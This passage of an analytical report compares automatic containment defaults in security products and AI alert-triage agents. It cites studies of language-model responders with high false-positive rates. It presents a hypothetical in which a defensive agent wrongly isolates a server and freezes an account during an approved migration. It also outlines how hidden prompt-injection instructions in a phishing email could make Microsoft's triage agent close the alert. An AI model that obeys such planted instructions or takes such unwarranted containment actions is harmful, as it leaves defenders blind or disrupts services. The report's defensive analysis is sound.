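Darktrace argues that the hour would have given the security team time to get back online. Perhaps it would have, and the product might have extended the block or escalated if it had detected more suspicious activity from the device. But Darktrace's analysts alerted the customer because of the calls to the control servers. If the block had prevented those calls, the customer might have learned about the intruder later.

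Darktrace also chose this case, and it sells the mode that the case supports. It could search the same data for incidents in which an analyst rejected a proposed block because the traffic was legitimate. Unless it publishes those incidents, nobody outside Darktrace can tell how often confirmation mode prevents a mistake.

### Attacks that autonomous mode did not stop

Kim's report on Hola allows a rough comparison because it covers one customer in each mode. On February 22, 2026, a device at the customer in confirmation mode downloaded a program that was probably designed to fetch more malware. Darktrace proposed blocking connections to the addresses and ports involved, stopping all outgoing connections, and holding the device to its pattern of life. All three actions needed approval, and Kim doesn't say whether anyone gave it.

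The other customer had chosen fully autonomous mode. According to Kim, the product disrupted the activity as soon as its models detected it. Even so, three devices downloaded what was probably a cryptocurrency miner, on March 10, 13 and 17. The product may have prevented the miner from doing much afterwards, but acting on the first device did not keep the file off the other two. The two networks had different malware, so they are only loosely comparable.

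Confirmation mode also gets too much of the blame in some cases. Zaharka's customer, a European company, lost about 70 GiB of data to the Medusa ransomware group, which then encrypted files. Fourteen of Darktrace's response models triggered during the attack, including ones for network scanning, large outgoing transfers and ransomware, but every action needed approval. Connections to the attackers' servers continued for more than 20 days, which was long enough for staff to approve a block. The product also covered only part of the network and did not monitor the device from which the attackers began scanning.

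Coverage was also the problem in Evzona's case. The attacker scanned the network on the first day and encrypted thousands of files on the fourth. Evzona writes that a full deployment could have disrupted the attack early. Whether the feature asks for confirmation or acts autonomously makes no difference on a device the customer has excluded from it.

The most useful counterexample is an attack on a healthcare organization where Autonomous Response was active. *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) reports that attackers from the World Leaks group probably got in through a network appliance in October 2025. They moved between machines for three months, sent more than 80 GB to a cloud storage service in late December, and encrypted the organization's data in January 2026.

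Darktrace blocked suspicious connections early on, but the attack resumed when the blocks expired. It responded again at later stages, and the attackers still continued. According to Kelly, time-limited blocks only help if people use the time to remove the attacker. A longer block would have given the organization more time, but in a hospital, for example, a long block applied by mistake could cut off a machine that staff need for patients.

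## Mistaken and provoked containment

Microsoft puts the precision of Defender's containment actions at 99%. The remaining mistakes can still be damaging, and the figure doesn't account for attackers who trigger containment on purpose.

### What 99% precision leaves out

Suppose Defender contains 1,000 devices and accounts at a precision of exactly 99%:

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10

About ten of them had nothing to do with an attack. The true number could be higher or lower, because the figure counts detector hits rather than containments. If 1% of the roughly 68,000 attacks Defender disrupts each month were false alarms, that would be about 680 a month worldwide, though most customers would probably see none.

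Missed attacks don't affect precision. If attackers had taken over 1,980 devices and accounts, Defender's 990 correct containments would have covered only half of them, but its precision would still be 99%. A vendor can often raise precision by acting only in the clearest cases, but it will then miss more attacks.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured both kinds of error in a simulated environment modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model judged the alerts for 73 attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system isolated whatever the model called malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alerts it called benign, and sent the rest to a person.

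| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real ones. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted legitimate activity, such as an engineer's work on an incident, giving a precision of about 88%. When Canale required 95% confidence, 1.3 of 14 daily actions were mistaken, a precision of about 91%, so the model was wrong more often than its stated confidence implied. The simulation covered only two days and drew its human review times from an assumed distribution, so neither column predicts what a real team would achieve.

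AI agents did worse in *OpenSec* (January 2026), which tested language models as incident responders in scenarios with adversarial evidence. Their false-positive rates ranged from 45% to 82.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began containment 27% of the way through an episode, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest false-positive rate, began at 70%. Newer models may well be better, but a customer can't assume that Microsoft's figure for its own tested detectors applies to an agent.

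### A laptop and an administrator

Precision also gives every mistake the same weight. The harm from a wrong containment depends on what the asset does and how long it stays blocked:

harm = harm per hour × hours until release

Suppose nine of the ten innocent assets are laptops and the tenth is an administrator's account. If each laptop is offline for four hours, nine people lose 36 working hours between them. That is annoying but fairly easy to fix, because an analyst can release a laptop by hand and Defender's automatic isolation otherwise expires. Other vendors use time limits too. Check Point's documentation for an automated workflow, *Isolate endpoint device*, gives a default duration of one day when the isolation needs an administrator's approval.

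Mistakenly disabling an administrator's account could easily do more harm than the other nine mistakes. The administrator can't log in to the servers that the rest of the company depends on, and if they were repairing one, the repair stops. Unlike an isolation, the lockout may last until another administrator enables the account again. A small company may not have another administrator on duty, or the locked-out one may be the person who would have investigated the alert.

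*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for setting the conditions under which defensive agents may act alone, describes a hypothetical case. An agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical server, as happens in a ransomware attack. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes an account that the server's software uses, which takes down a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved data migration. The agent could have avoided the mistake if someone had entered the planned migration into the system that controls the agent.

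### Documented mistakes

The clearest public cases from recent years involve faulty updates or maintenance, which can affect many customers at once.

In April 2025 Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained login tokens, which keep a user signed in, for a small percentage of users. It invalidated the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one of the resulting lockouts first-hand. The author couldn't sign in to Teams, found no mention of the problem on Microsoft's service health page, and regained access by resetting the password. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported lockouts at various organizations. Some affected accounts had passwords used nowhere else, which made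 a real leak unlikely.

The IT service provider Mechdyne describes an incident in which machines were mistakenly isolated on the evening of a New Year's Day, but doesn't give the year. A Defender update had flagged softwarescanner.exe, a legitimate program from the management software company N-able. Mechdyne says SentinelOne, a competing EDR product, reacted to that update by quarantining the file and disconnecting the affected machines from the network.

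Mechdyne's staff noticed within minutes but left the machines offline until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine, because they couldn't rule out that an attacker had tampered with N-able's software. A team can reverse an isolation at any time, as Microsoft says, but a careful team first has to establish that the isolation was a mistake. During a holiday, that could take much longer than the release itself.

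In May 2026 Defender's antivirus wrongly quarantined part of Datto RMM, a program that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. The affected computers could still reach the network but appeared offline to the people managing them. *Datto RMM* (2026), a status notice from the program's maker, Kaseya, said that Microsoft offered no automated way to reverse the quarantine, so customers had to repair the devices by hand. The same thing happened on June 29, and customers again had to repair devices themselves. Kaseya reported resolving the second incident about five and a half hours after identifying it.

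Two other cases had less serious documented effects. Trend Micro (2025) confirmed in October that its behavior monitoring had blocked legitimate programs related to Windows Update. N-able's *Advisory* (2026) reported in May that SentinelOne flagged its own older files as malicious after an upgrade. N-able warned that this could trigger automated responses, depending on the customer's policy.

Mistakes can therefore be very unevenly spread even when they average ten per 1,000 containments. A company might have none for two years and then have 50 machines wrongly contained in one morning because they all run the same misidentified program.

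None of these cases involved attack disruption, the Defender feature behind the 99% figure. On Microsoft's community forum, an administrator posting as mtcsb asked how to turn off all of the feature's automatic actions against accounts. Another user replied that, in their experience, it had seldom acted and had been right every time. One user's experience is limited evidence, but it fits Microsoft's figure. The lack of public counterexamples is weaker evidence, since a company that Defender wrongly locked out has little reason to publicize the mistake.

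### Enriquez's incident and test

Automatic containment can also cause trouble when the product is right. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper the SANS Institute published in May, examines how large-scale automatic responses affect an organization. CSO Online reported on two parts of the paper, a real incident and a test.

In the spring of 2025, an employee fell for a phishing message and entered their password on a malicious website. Defender detected this and, within minutes, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize that Defender had made these changes and took them for signs that an attacker was spreading through the network. They called in the security leadership, although Defender had already contained the incident.

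Microsoft would presumably count this as a success in its statistics, because the employee's password really had been stolen. The problem arose because the analysts didn't know what their product did by default. Defender marks such incidents with a tag and a banner, but these only help analysts who open the right incident page and understand the banner.

In the test, Enriquez triggered Defender's automatic response, which disabled all 18 accounts in a trial environment, including the domain administrator's, and made the domain inaccessible.

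This shows that the outcome is possible in an environment that Enriquez built and controlled, but not how often an attacker could achieve it in a company with thousands of accounts, several administrators and analysts watching. Microsoft may also have changed the detectors since. Still, 18 out of 18 is a worrying result, because nothing in the product prevented it from containing the account needed to repair the damage. Precision offers little protection either, because a detector that reacts to a deliberate provocation has, in a sense, correctly noticed hostile activity.

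CSO Online linked the paper's warning to the new device isolation, but the test disabled accounts, which Defender had already been doing by default.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. As general guidance, it advised customers to keep attack disruption enabled because opting out "materially increases risk", especially in multi-stage attacks, where a few minutes can make a large difference. It advised customers who want more control to exclude particular users, devices or address ranges and adjust the automation level of their device groups.

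This advice is reasonable, but Microsoft's own documentation makes it harder to follow. *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions, while an older page, *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, gives sensitive accounts as an example of what a customer might exclude. An administrator who reads both could reasonably be unsure whether to exclude the emergency account.

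The device settings are confusing too. On the exclusions page, Microsoft describes the most cautious "semi" level as one where "all remediation actions require approval". Attack disruption still acts without approval at that level, so a customer who chose it in order to approve each containment would not be able to. Device groups also don't affect whether Defender disables an account, which depends on a separate list of excluded users.

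To turn attack disruption off completely, a customer must open a support case and briefly explain why. Defender then still sends alerts but takes no automatic action. Darktrace's confirmation mode prepares a containment and waits for a person to approve it, but Microsoft documents no such setting for attack disruption. For each asset, the customer can either let Defender act alone or leave the whole response to staff.

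### When a person could approve in time

The risk of waiting for approval depends on how quickly attackers move. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. In criminal attacks in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. No approval process can keep up with the fastest case. Defender would also have been too slow at its speed in Microsoft's QNET case, where isolation took 128 seconds from the first detection.

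An analyst who is already at a desk and answers within five minutes would usually be fast enough against an attack of average speed. The analyst in Canale's simulation took a median of 28.7 minutes, which would leave almost no margin. Many attacks may be faster than average, and their speed is measured from the first access, which may come well before the first alert.

The security company Sophos found that attackers deploy 88% of ransomware outside business hours and need only 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory (NCN Online, *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026*, 2026). If an approval request arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody sees it until 8, the attacker has had time to reach Active Directory and use it. Microsoft gives an example from August 2023, when an attack on a medical research lab began at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Defender contained the compromised account before the attacker did any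 damage. This is the vendor's own account, but the attack's timing is consistent with Sophos's finding.

For ordinary laptops at night, Microsoft has the better argument. The user is asleep and loses nothing if the isolation is a mistake, provided somebody releases the laptop in the morning. During office hours, a company with analysts on duty could have them approve the isolation first.

Attackers want administrators' accounts most, so excluding them all from automatic containment would help an intruder. But if Defender disables them all, nobody can manage the response. A sensible compromise is to exclude one or two closely guarded emergency accounts and let Defender act on the rest. If Enriquez's trial environment had contained such an account, somebody could probably have used it to enable the other 17.

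This requires a customer to decide in advance. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic response is most important for organizations with too few security staff. He also warned that if these organizations leave the features unconfigured, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Since attack disruption runs by default, the customers who most need its protection have probably done the least to configure it.

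### Limits on how far a mistake can spread

A product can also limit how many actions it takes in a given period. In Cortex XDR, an endpoint security product from Palo Alto Networks, customers can write rules that isolate machines automatically. The company's *Automation settings* advises administrators to consider first setting a cap on isolations, such as ten machines in one hour. The product has similar caps for running scripts and ending processes. If the setting is off, there is no cap. Customers can also exclude machines from an individual rule.

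A cap on hourly isolations would limit the disruption if a product mistook the IT department's script, which runs on 400 laptops, for malware. At ten isolations an hour, 390 laptops would still work after the first hour, and somebody would probably have complained by then. But if the script were real ransomware, those 390 laptops would still be exposed. A cap therefore works best if the product alerts a person when it reaches the limit.

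One connector from TheHive Project, which publishes open-source security software, has a stricter limit. It refuses any request to isolate more than one machine unless the customer changes the default setting. This keeps a single careless request from isolating many machines, but it does not stop a workflow that sends 400 separate requests.

Other safeguards reduce the harm from each mistake. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* explains how to keep chosen programs and addresses reachable on an isolated device, so an administrator can still repair it remotely. Check Point's *Isolate potentially Infected Endpoint Security device (enforced by Endpoint)* lets customers choose between automatic isolation and isolation after an administrator approves.

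*SecODD* suggests that an agent should need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains a critical server, and should lose its authority after repeated mistakes on the same kind of asset. In the New Year's Day case, a customer might have counted Defender and SentinelOne as two independent signs, but if Mechdyne is right, SentinelOne was reacting to Microsoft's mistake.

Enriquez calls for safeguards that consider an account's privileges. Microsoft's overview, setup guide and exclusion instructions mention no cap on how many accounts attack disruption may disable at once, and no rule that keeps at least one administrator's account working. Until Microsoft documents such a rule, customers have to exclude an emergency account from attack disruption themselves, and should test that it can still log in and re-enable the others.

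## Automated removal of malicious files and email

Isolating the accountant's laptop leaves the malicious script on its disk, and copies of the email that delivered it may still be in other mailboxes. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint removes files, and Defender for Office 365 removes email. Both products have had a feature called automated investigation and response. By default, it has quarantined new customers' malicious files without approval since August 2020, but has left malicious email in the mailbox until somebody approved its removal.

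### From an alert to a verdict

Until September 2026, an alert on a device usually started an automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, a Microsoft employee, 2021) lists what these investigations inspected: files, running programs, Windows services, registry keys (where Windows stores its settings) and anything else that might hold evidence. Each item received a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found, according to Microsoft in May 2026.

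For each malicious item, Defender created a remediation action, such as quarantining a file, stopping a service or removing a scheduled task. If a laptop was switched off, the action waited in a queue and ran when the laptop was turned on again. Analysts could undo an action on one device or across the whole organization.

If Defender found the same script on a colleague's computer, it also added that computer to the investigation. Once it had found the script on ten or more devices this way, it needed approval to expand further. This requirement didn't cover devices that raised their own alerts. If the IT department's script set off an alert on each of the 400 laptops, Defender apparently added all those alerts to the investigation without approval.

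### Which folders needed approval

Whether a remediation action ran or waited depended on the automation level of the laptop's device group. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, as it stood in June 2024, describes five levels. The three "semi" levels differed in where a file had to be for its removal to need approval:

| Automation level | Script in a temporary folder | Script in the user's documents | Script in the Windows folder |
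|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Semi, core folders | Removed | Removed | Waits |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Removed | Waits | Waits |
| Semi, all folders | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |

The reason is probably that removing the wrong file from the Windows folder could stop the computer from working, whereas most programs can run without their temporary files.

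At the last level, Defender did not investigate, so it proposed no actions for an analyst to approve. Its antivirus could still act without approval, depending on its settings.

Pending actions expired after seven days, and Defender then treated them as rejected, so a team that never opened the list rejected every action by default. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) suggests that some customers may have gone years without looking at any of the removals Defender proposed. Everywan sells security monitoring and so has a commercial interest in this suggestion, but it follows directly from the seven-day rule.

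### How full automation became the default

When Microsoft introduced automated investigation, every removal needed approval by default. Tenants (individual customers' spaces in Microsoft's cloud) created on or after August 16, 2020 started with full automation. From February 16, 2021, Microsoft also moved existing customers to full automation if they had opted into public previews. Neither change overrode an automation level that a customer had already set for a device group. In Defender for Business, the version for smaller companies, Microsoft preset full automation on every device and customers couldn't change it.

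Microsoft also removed the general on/off option for automated investigation from the product's advanced settings. In its March 2026 instructions, Microsoft said the feature was now on by default.

The feature's default therefore depended on the customer's history. It removed files automatically for a company that joined in late 2020, but waited for approval for one that joined in 2019, never defined device groups and stayed out of previews. The preview customers are the odd case, because Microsoft treated their agreement to try unfinished features as a reason to change who approves the removal of their files. Administrators can now turn certain previews on or off one by one, using a page listed under November 2026 in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Microsoft's announcements.

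In the 2021 post, israelcohen justified the new default by citing better detection accuracy, the new option to undo actions and improvements to the investigation system. israelcohen also argued that customers left at the semi level stayed at high risk while actions waited for approval, and reported that organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those at lower levels.

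The 40% figure is believable, but it is weaker evidence for full automation than it seems. An action that expires unapproved after seven days removes nothing, so full automation will produce more removals almost regardless of how accurate the verdicts are. The comparison omits how many legitimate files each group lost. Customers who chose full automation may also have differed from the others in ways that affected how much malware they had. The figure is also old. The 2021 post attributes it to data from "the past year", and Everywan found the same figure, still attributed to the past year, in Microsoft's documentation in August 2026.

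### What the 2026 retirement did to approval

In July 2026 Microsoft announced that automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint would end as a separate feature in early September. According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), the always-on antivirus already includes the same protection and detects and responds to threats automatically. The change stops analysts from starting investigations by hand and breaks any playbook that starts one. Microsoft tells analysts to run a full antivirus scan instead.

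Everywan objects that a scan only looks for malicious files on one machine, whereas an investigation also followed a threat to other machines and gave each piece of evidence a verdict. This is a fair complaint for an analyst to make. Everywan also concedes that most customers never used the button and don't need to do anything.

Customers who had chosen a semi level so that they could approve removals have more reason to worry. Microsoft's notice doesn't mention automation levels or pending actions. On August 31, the day before the deadline for updating playbooks, Everywan found that a page carrying the retirement notice still documented all five levels. Releasebot lists no change to the levels among Microsoft's announcements from August to December. The levels may also still affect attack disruption, which in June 2026 skipped devices set to "no automated response".

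No public document establishes whether customers at a semi level can still hold the removal of a file for approval. Most likely few removals still wait, because the levels governed actions that came out of investigations, Microsoft has ended those investigations, and the antivirus has its own settings. If so, the remaining semi customers went from "waits for approval" to "runs by default" in September 2026, under a notice that told most of them no action was required. An administrator can get some idea by checking whether Defender's Action center lists any pending removals from a device that are dated after early September. A customer who depends on approval should ask Microsoft.

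In November 2026 Microsoft described a new Defender antivirus response to ClickFix attacks, in which a web page persuades somebody to copy a command and run it. Defender now checks what the user copies and clears a malicious command from the clipboard before the user can paste it. Microsoft is rolling this out to all devices that run Defender's antivirus and expects to finish by the end of the year, so it runs by default. There is no time to ask an analyst first, because the user pastes the command within seconds.

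In August 2026 Microsoft added an audit mode for Linux in which its antivirus raises alerts about malware but doesn't quarantine files or stop programs. Microsoft intends it for customers who want to test the product on sensitive systems before they let it act.

### Email still waits for approval

An automated investigation in Defender for Office 365 can start when a user reports a message or clicks a malicious link, or when a mailbox behaves suspiciously, according to the practitioner blog jeffreyappel.nl. It then looks for related messages and groups them into a cluster. If an invoice with a malicious script went to 30 employees, the cluster should contain all 30 copies, and Defender proposes removing any still in mailboxes.

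By default, the security team must approve the removal of malicious email, according to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* (October 2025). Administrators can waive approval for chosen types of message cluster. Petri's *Microsoft Launches Auto-Remediation for Email Threats in Defender for Office 365* reports that this option entered preview in May 2025 and later became generally available. It initially covered clusters of messages that contain the same malicious file and clusters that contain the same malicious link.

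In December 2025 Microsoft added a third type, for messages that resemble a malicious one. According to jeffreyappel.nl, Defender looks for messages that share two features with it, such as the same subject line and sender domain, or similar body text and the same sending address. Microsoft said in its announcement that this type is also off by default.

Even after an administrator has turned the option on, the only automatic action is a soft delete, which moves a message to a folder from which an administrator can restore it. Removing a cluster of more than 10,000 messages still requires approval. In a company with 400 employees this limit will hardly ever matter, since a phishing message sent once to everybody produces a cluster of 400.

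The December 2025 announcement is the most recent to state the default explicitly, but later ones give no sign of a change. In its late August 2026 notice retiring the endpoint feature, Microsoft specified that automated investigation of email would stay as it was. In a separate announcement updated the same month, Microsoft (2026) said it was replacing the automatic refresh of email investigations with a button and shortening their names. In late 2026, removing email after an investigation therefore almost certainly still requires approval by default, and happens automatically only for the clusters an administrator has selected.

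Delivered messages may still be removed without a person's approval when the new automation is off. A reader commented on jeffreyappel.nl that messages were being quarantined with it off, and suspected zero-hour auto purge, which removes delivered messages that Microsoft's filters later recognize as malicious. The reply was that both features use the same mechanism, which doesn't explain why messages were quarantined with the automation off. The purge is probably a separate response with its own settings, so a customer who wants to approve every removal would have to check the settings for both.

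### Why a file and a message might need different defaults

Microsoft's 2021 arguments for removing files automatically could also apply to email. Analysts can reverse the soft deletion of an email, just as they can release a file from quarantine. Microsoft's documentation lists faster protection and less work for the security team as benefits of removing email automatically, but it doesn't explain why removal requires approval by default. There are some good reasons to require it.

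Unlike a verdict on a single file, a verdict on an email cluster can cover messages with different contents. For example, an attacker might take over a supplier's mailbox and send a malicious attachment under the subject "Invoice for March". If the supplier has also sent genuine invoices with that subject from the same domain, a cluster based on subject and domain could include them. A cluster based on the malicious attachment would avoid this problem, so a customer who wants some automation could sensibly start with that type.

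People are also much less likely to notice when a message disappears by mistake. When Defender wrongly quarantined part of Datto RMM in May 2026, administrators could see that something was wrong because computers disappeared from their screens. If Defender deletes a genuine invoice before the accountant has read it, the accountant doesn't know it is missing and the supplier assumes it arrived. The first sign may be a payment reminder a month later. By then an administrator may be unable to restore the message, depending on the mailbox's retention settings. Microsoft also tells customers to check whether they have a legal duty to keep email, including malicious email.

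Delay also usually does less harm with email, because a phishing message does nothing until somebody opens it, whereas a malicious script that is already running can do damage every minute. If a message arrives at 2 a.m. and an analyst approves its removal at 8, most recipients will still be asleep or on their way to work. This argument is much weaker during office hours, and it fails for a company whose analysts take days to work through pending actions.

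### SentinelOne's policy modes

SentinelOne, whose EDR product mistakenly isolated machines in Mechdyne's New Year's Day case, keeps much of its documentation behind a customer login. The most detailed public description of its defaults comes from a reseller. Sherweb's *SentinelOne Best Practices for Policy Modes*, which dates from May 2025 or later, compares the default settings with the recommended ones:

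| Setting | Default | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats judged malicious (high confidence) | Protect | Protect |
| Threats judged suspicious (low confidence) | Detect | Protect |
| Automatic action under Protect | Kill and quarantine | Kill and quarantine |
| Disconnect the device from the network | Off | Off |

Under the Protect setting, the software on the device immediately kills the process (the running program) and quarantines the file. SonicWall's *Capture Client Threat Protection Auto-mitigation Actions*, which covers a product built on SentinelOne, describes quarantine as encrypting the program file and moving it to a confined location. Under the Detect setting, the software only sends an alert, and an analyst has to decide what to do.

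If Sherweb's table is accurate, SentinelOne by default kills and quarantines threats it detects with high confidence and leaves uncertain cases to a person. Under Microsoft's semi levels, the same verdict could lead to automatic removal or a request for approval, depending on which folder the file was in. Basing the decision on confidence seems the more natural choice, but it doesn't protect a Windows system file that the product wrongly flags with high confidence.

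SentinelOne can also reverse changes that malware made to the system (remediate) and restore files after a ransomware attack from earlier Windows snapshots (rollback). It keeps the snapshots by default, but Sherweb treats both actions as optional, so they would run only once set up. Sherweb suggests leaving them off if analysts want to investigate each threat first. Guardz's *Mitigation and Threat Actions*, based on SentinelOne documentation from August 2024, says neither action is available for a threat caught before it runs, because it hasn't changed anything yet.

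The resellers' guides sometimes contradict each other and themselves. A deployment checklist from Guardz states that Protect always includes remediation, then tells customers to enable remediation as a separate step. Sherweb calls Detect for suspicious threats the "default recommended policy mode for mass deployments", but its settings table recommends Protect. SentinelOne's ransomware warranty may partly explain the disagreement, because it requires Protect for both kinds of threat. A customer who wants the warranty has to let the product kill programs it has classified only as suspicious, and accept more false alarms.

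Customers may also start in a more cautious mode than the default. The University of Toronto advises its departments to start in SentinelOne's Detect mode to find false positives, then activate Protect on every device. An employee in a department that follows this advice would see no automatic quarantine in the first weeks, whatever SentinelOne's default is. Guardz suggests keeping servers in Detect for longer.

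### CrowdStrike's default policy

CrowdStrike describes well what its product can do to a malicious file, but apparently not what it does by default. *prevention_policy_windows*, CrowdStrike's reference for customers who manage their settings with code, covers dozens of switches. One kills processes that appear to be stealing passwords. Another quarantines program files that the product has blocked and registers CrowdStrike as the computer's antivirus, which turns off Windows Defender. A third, advanced remediation, kills processes, quarantines files, removes scheduled tasks and deletes the registry values that start malware at startup.

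CrowdStrike customers set separate levels for detection and prevention in its machine-learning detectors. CrowdStrike's *How to Prevent Malware Infections with Falcon Endpoint Protection* explains that this lets a customer receive alerts about files that are only slightly suspicious without blocking them. No setting in the reference makes the product prepare a removal and wait for approval. The sample policy there has most protections on, but it is an example of how to write the code, not reliable evidence of a new customer's settings.

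Every CrowdStrike customer has a default policy. The University of Illinois' *Endpoint Security, CrowdStrike, Prevention Policies*, last updated in 2021, explains that a device gets this policy when no other policy applies to any of its groups. For further detail, the university refers its staff to CrowdStrike's official documentation, which requires a login. A buyer therefore has to ask CrowdStrike or check the settings screen to find out whether the product quarantines files by default, ideally before installing it on the first device.

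The buyer should also ask whether a "blocked" file is quarantined or only stopped from running. At the time of the University of Illinois guide, CrowdStrike's ransomware and exploit protections stopped a malicious file from running but did not quarantine it. On the accountant's laptop, the script would have been harmless for the moment, but somebody would still have had to remove it from the disk.

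## AI agents that sort and close alerts

Several vendors now sell AI agents that triage security alerts. These agents usually leave real attacks to a person, but they differ in how they handle false alarms. Microsoft's agent closes them without approval once an administrator has set it up, whereas CrowdStrike's gives a verdict and lets the customer decide what to close.

### Why closing an alert is an action

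*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a real attack can continue undetected. Closing an alert about a laptop changes nothing on the laptop itself, but it ends the process that might have led somebody to disconnect it from the network.

A wrongly closed alert is also harder to notice than a wrong containment. The accountant will complain in the morning if a product isolates the laptop by mistake, but won't know if an agent wrongly closes the alert about the script. The analysts see only a shorter queue. They can reopen the alert at any time, but they first need a reason to look for it.

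Some real attacks look very much like false alarms. In the breach of 3CX, attackers hid malicious code in the company's own phone software. Vuksan (2026) uses this case in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence, and advises customers to test agents before letting them close alerts.

If a company leaves half its alerts unread, an agent that finds even some of the attacks among them clearly helps. The agent poses more risk at a company whose analysts would have read the alerts it closes.

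### Setting up Microsoft's triage agent

In August 2025 Microsoft released a public preview of the Phishing Triage Agent, which examines emails that employees report as suspicious. At the RSA Conference in 2026, Microsoft announced that a single agent, the Security Alert Triage Agent, would handle phishing, identity and cloud alerts. Customers who already had the phishing agent keep their settings and can add the new alert types.

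The agent does nothing until an administrator sets it up. According to Microsoft's undated documentation, as it stood in May 2026, the customer needs capacity in Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI service for security teams. The administrator then chooses which alerts the agent should handle:

| Alert type | Examples | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A message that an employee reported as malware or phishing | Generally available |
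| Identity | An attacker trying common passwords on many accounts, or a suspicious inbox rule | Preview |
| Cloud | Cryptocurrency mining, or attempts to disable security tools | Preview |

The identity category covered only three kinds of alert at that time, and the cloud category more than 50.

Next, the administrator gives the agent an identity. Microsoft recommends creating a new one in Entra ID, which has an identity type for AI agents. The administrator can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. An administrator's own account would give the agent far more permissions than it needs, so Microsoft tells customers who choose this option to use a dedicated account with minimal permissions.

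The agent requires fairly narrow permissions. For every alert type, it needs permission to read basic security data, use Security Copilot and manage alerts. For email alerts, it also needs permission to read the messages and data about them, such as sender and recipient. The required permissions don't include deleting messages, isolating devices or disabling accounts.

Permission to manage alerts doesn't let the agent destroy anything, but an attacker could still exploit it. The agent reads emails written by attackers, and one of them could contain hidden instructions to classify the message as harmless. If this prompt injection worked, the agent could close the alert about that email.

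### What happens to each alert

After setup, the agent starts whenever a relevant alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself, adds an "Agent" tag to the incident and examines the evidence, which for a reported email includes the text, links and attachments. It then either classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it, or classifies it as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst.

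Once set up, Microsoft's agent closes false alarms without waiting for a person's approval. The setup steps cover alert types, identity and permissions, but none of them keeps a false alarm open until a person confirms the verdict. An administrator who wants that confirmation can leave an alert type switched off or pause the agent, but then loses the agent's verdicts.

cristinadagamah (2025) writes in *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, that in most organizations more than 90% of the emails employees report are false alarms. Closing false alarms therefore affects most of the queue. The agent typically handles a report within 15 minutes, but an analyst must still approve the removal of any malicious email it finds.

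Microsoft records an explanation for each of the agent's verdicts and a diagram of the steps that led to it. Analysts can filter the incident list by the agent's tag to check what it closed. Microsoft advises giving the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent, because otherwise they might not be able to see the evidence it used.

Defender also has an older built-in rule that can automatically resolve alerts about emails that users report. The agent ignores alerts that are already resolved, so Microsoft disables such built-in rules during setup. For customers who had been using that rule, these alerts probably get more scrutiny with the agent than before.

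### Teaching the agent

As of May 2026, analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on email alerts, but not yet on identity or cloud alerts. An analyst changes the classification and explains why in ordinary language. By default, Microsoft only stores this comment for auditing. If the analyst chooses to use the comment to teach the agent, the agent turns it into a lesson, which the analyst can preview and save. The agent then applies the lesson to similar emails.

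One of Microsoft's example lessons is that emails claiming to be from benefits providers must come from a specific domain. Microsoft warns against vague lessons, such as treating all mass internal emails with attachments as phishing. The software checks whether a new lesson is relevant and whether it conflicts with an earlier one, and an administrator can reject a lesson later.

A bad lesson could have lasting effects. If an analyst wrongly teaches the agent that a supplier's invoices are legitimate, and an attacker later takes over the supplier's mailbox, the agent may be more likely to close reports about the attacker's emails. Microsoft says the agent uses lessons as supporting evidence, so it might still detect a malicious attachment.

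The feedback may also be lopsided. Analysts see harmless emails that the agent wrongly marks as phishing, because those stay in the queue, but they see phishing emails that it wrongly marks as harmless only if they search closed alerts. A team that corrects only the mistakes it sees could gradually teach the agent to close more alerts.

### The agent in Microsoft Perception

Perception, Microsoft's platform for coordinating AI agents across several kinds of security work, became generally available in November 2026. Microsoft (2026) says the Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of alerts in a typical Defender queue, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agent is right. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four agents for defenders are generally available, while integrations are still in preview.

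The preview labels from May may therefore be out of date. Perception customers can also set triggers to start the triage agent through a playbook before an analyst opens the alert. Microsoft says that the agent explains its verdicts so that analysts can act on them, and that security teams approve critical actions. Customers should ask whether closing an alert counts as a critical action, especially now that the agent covers so much of the queue.

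### CrowdStrike leaves the decision to the customer

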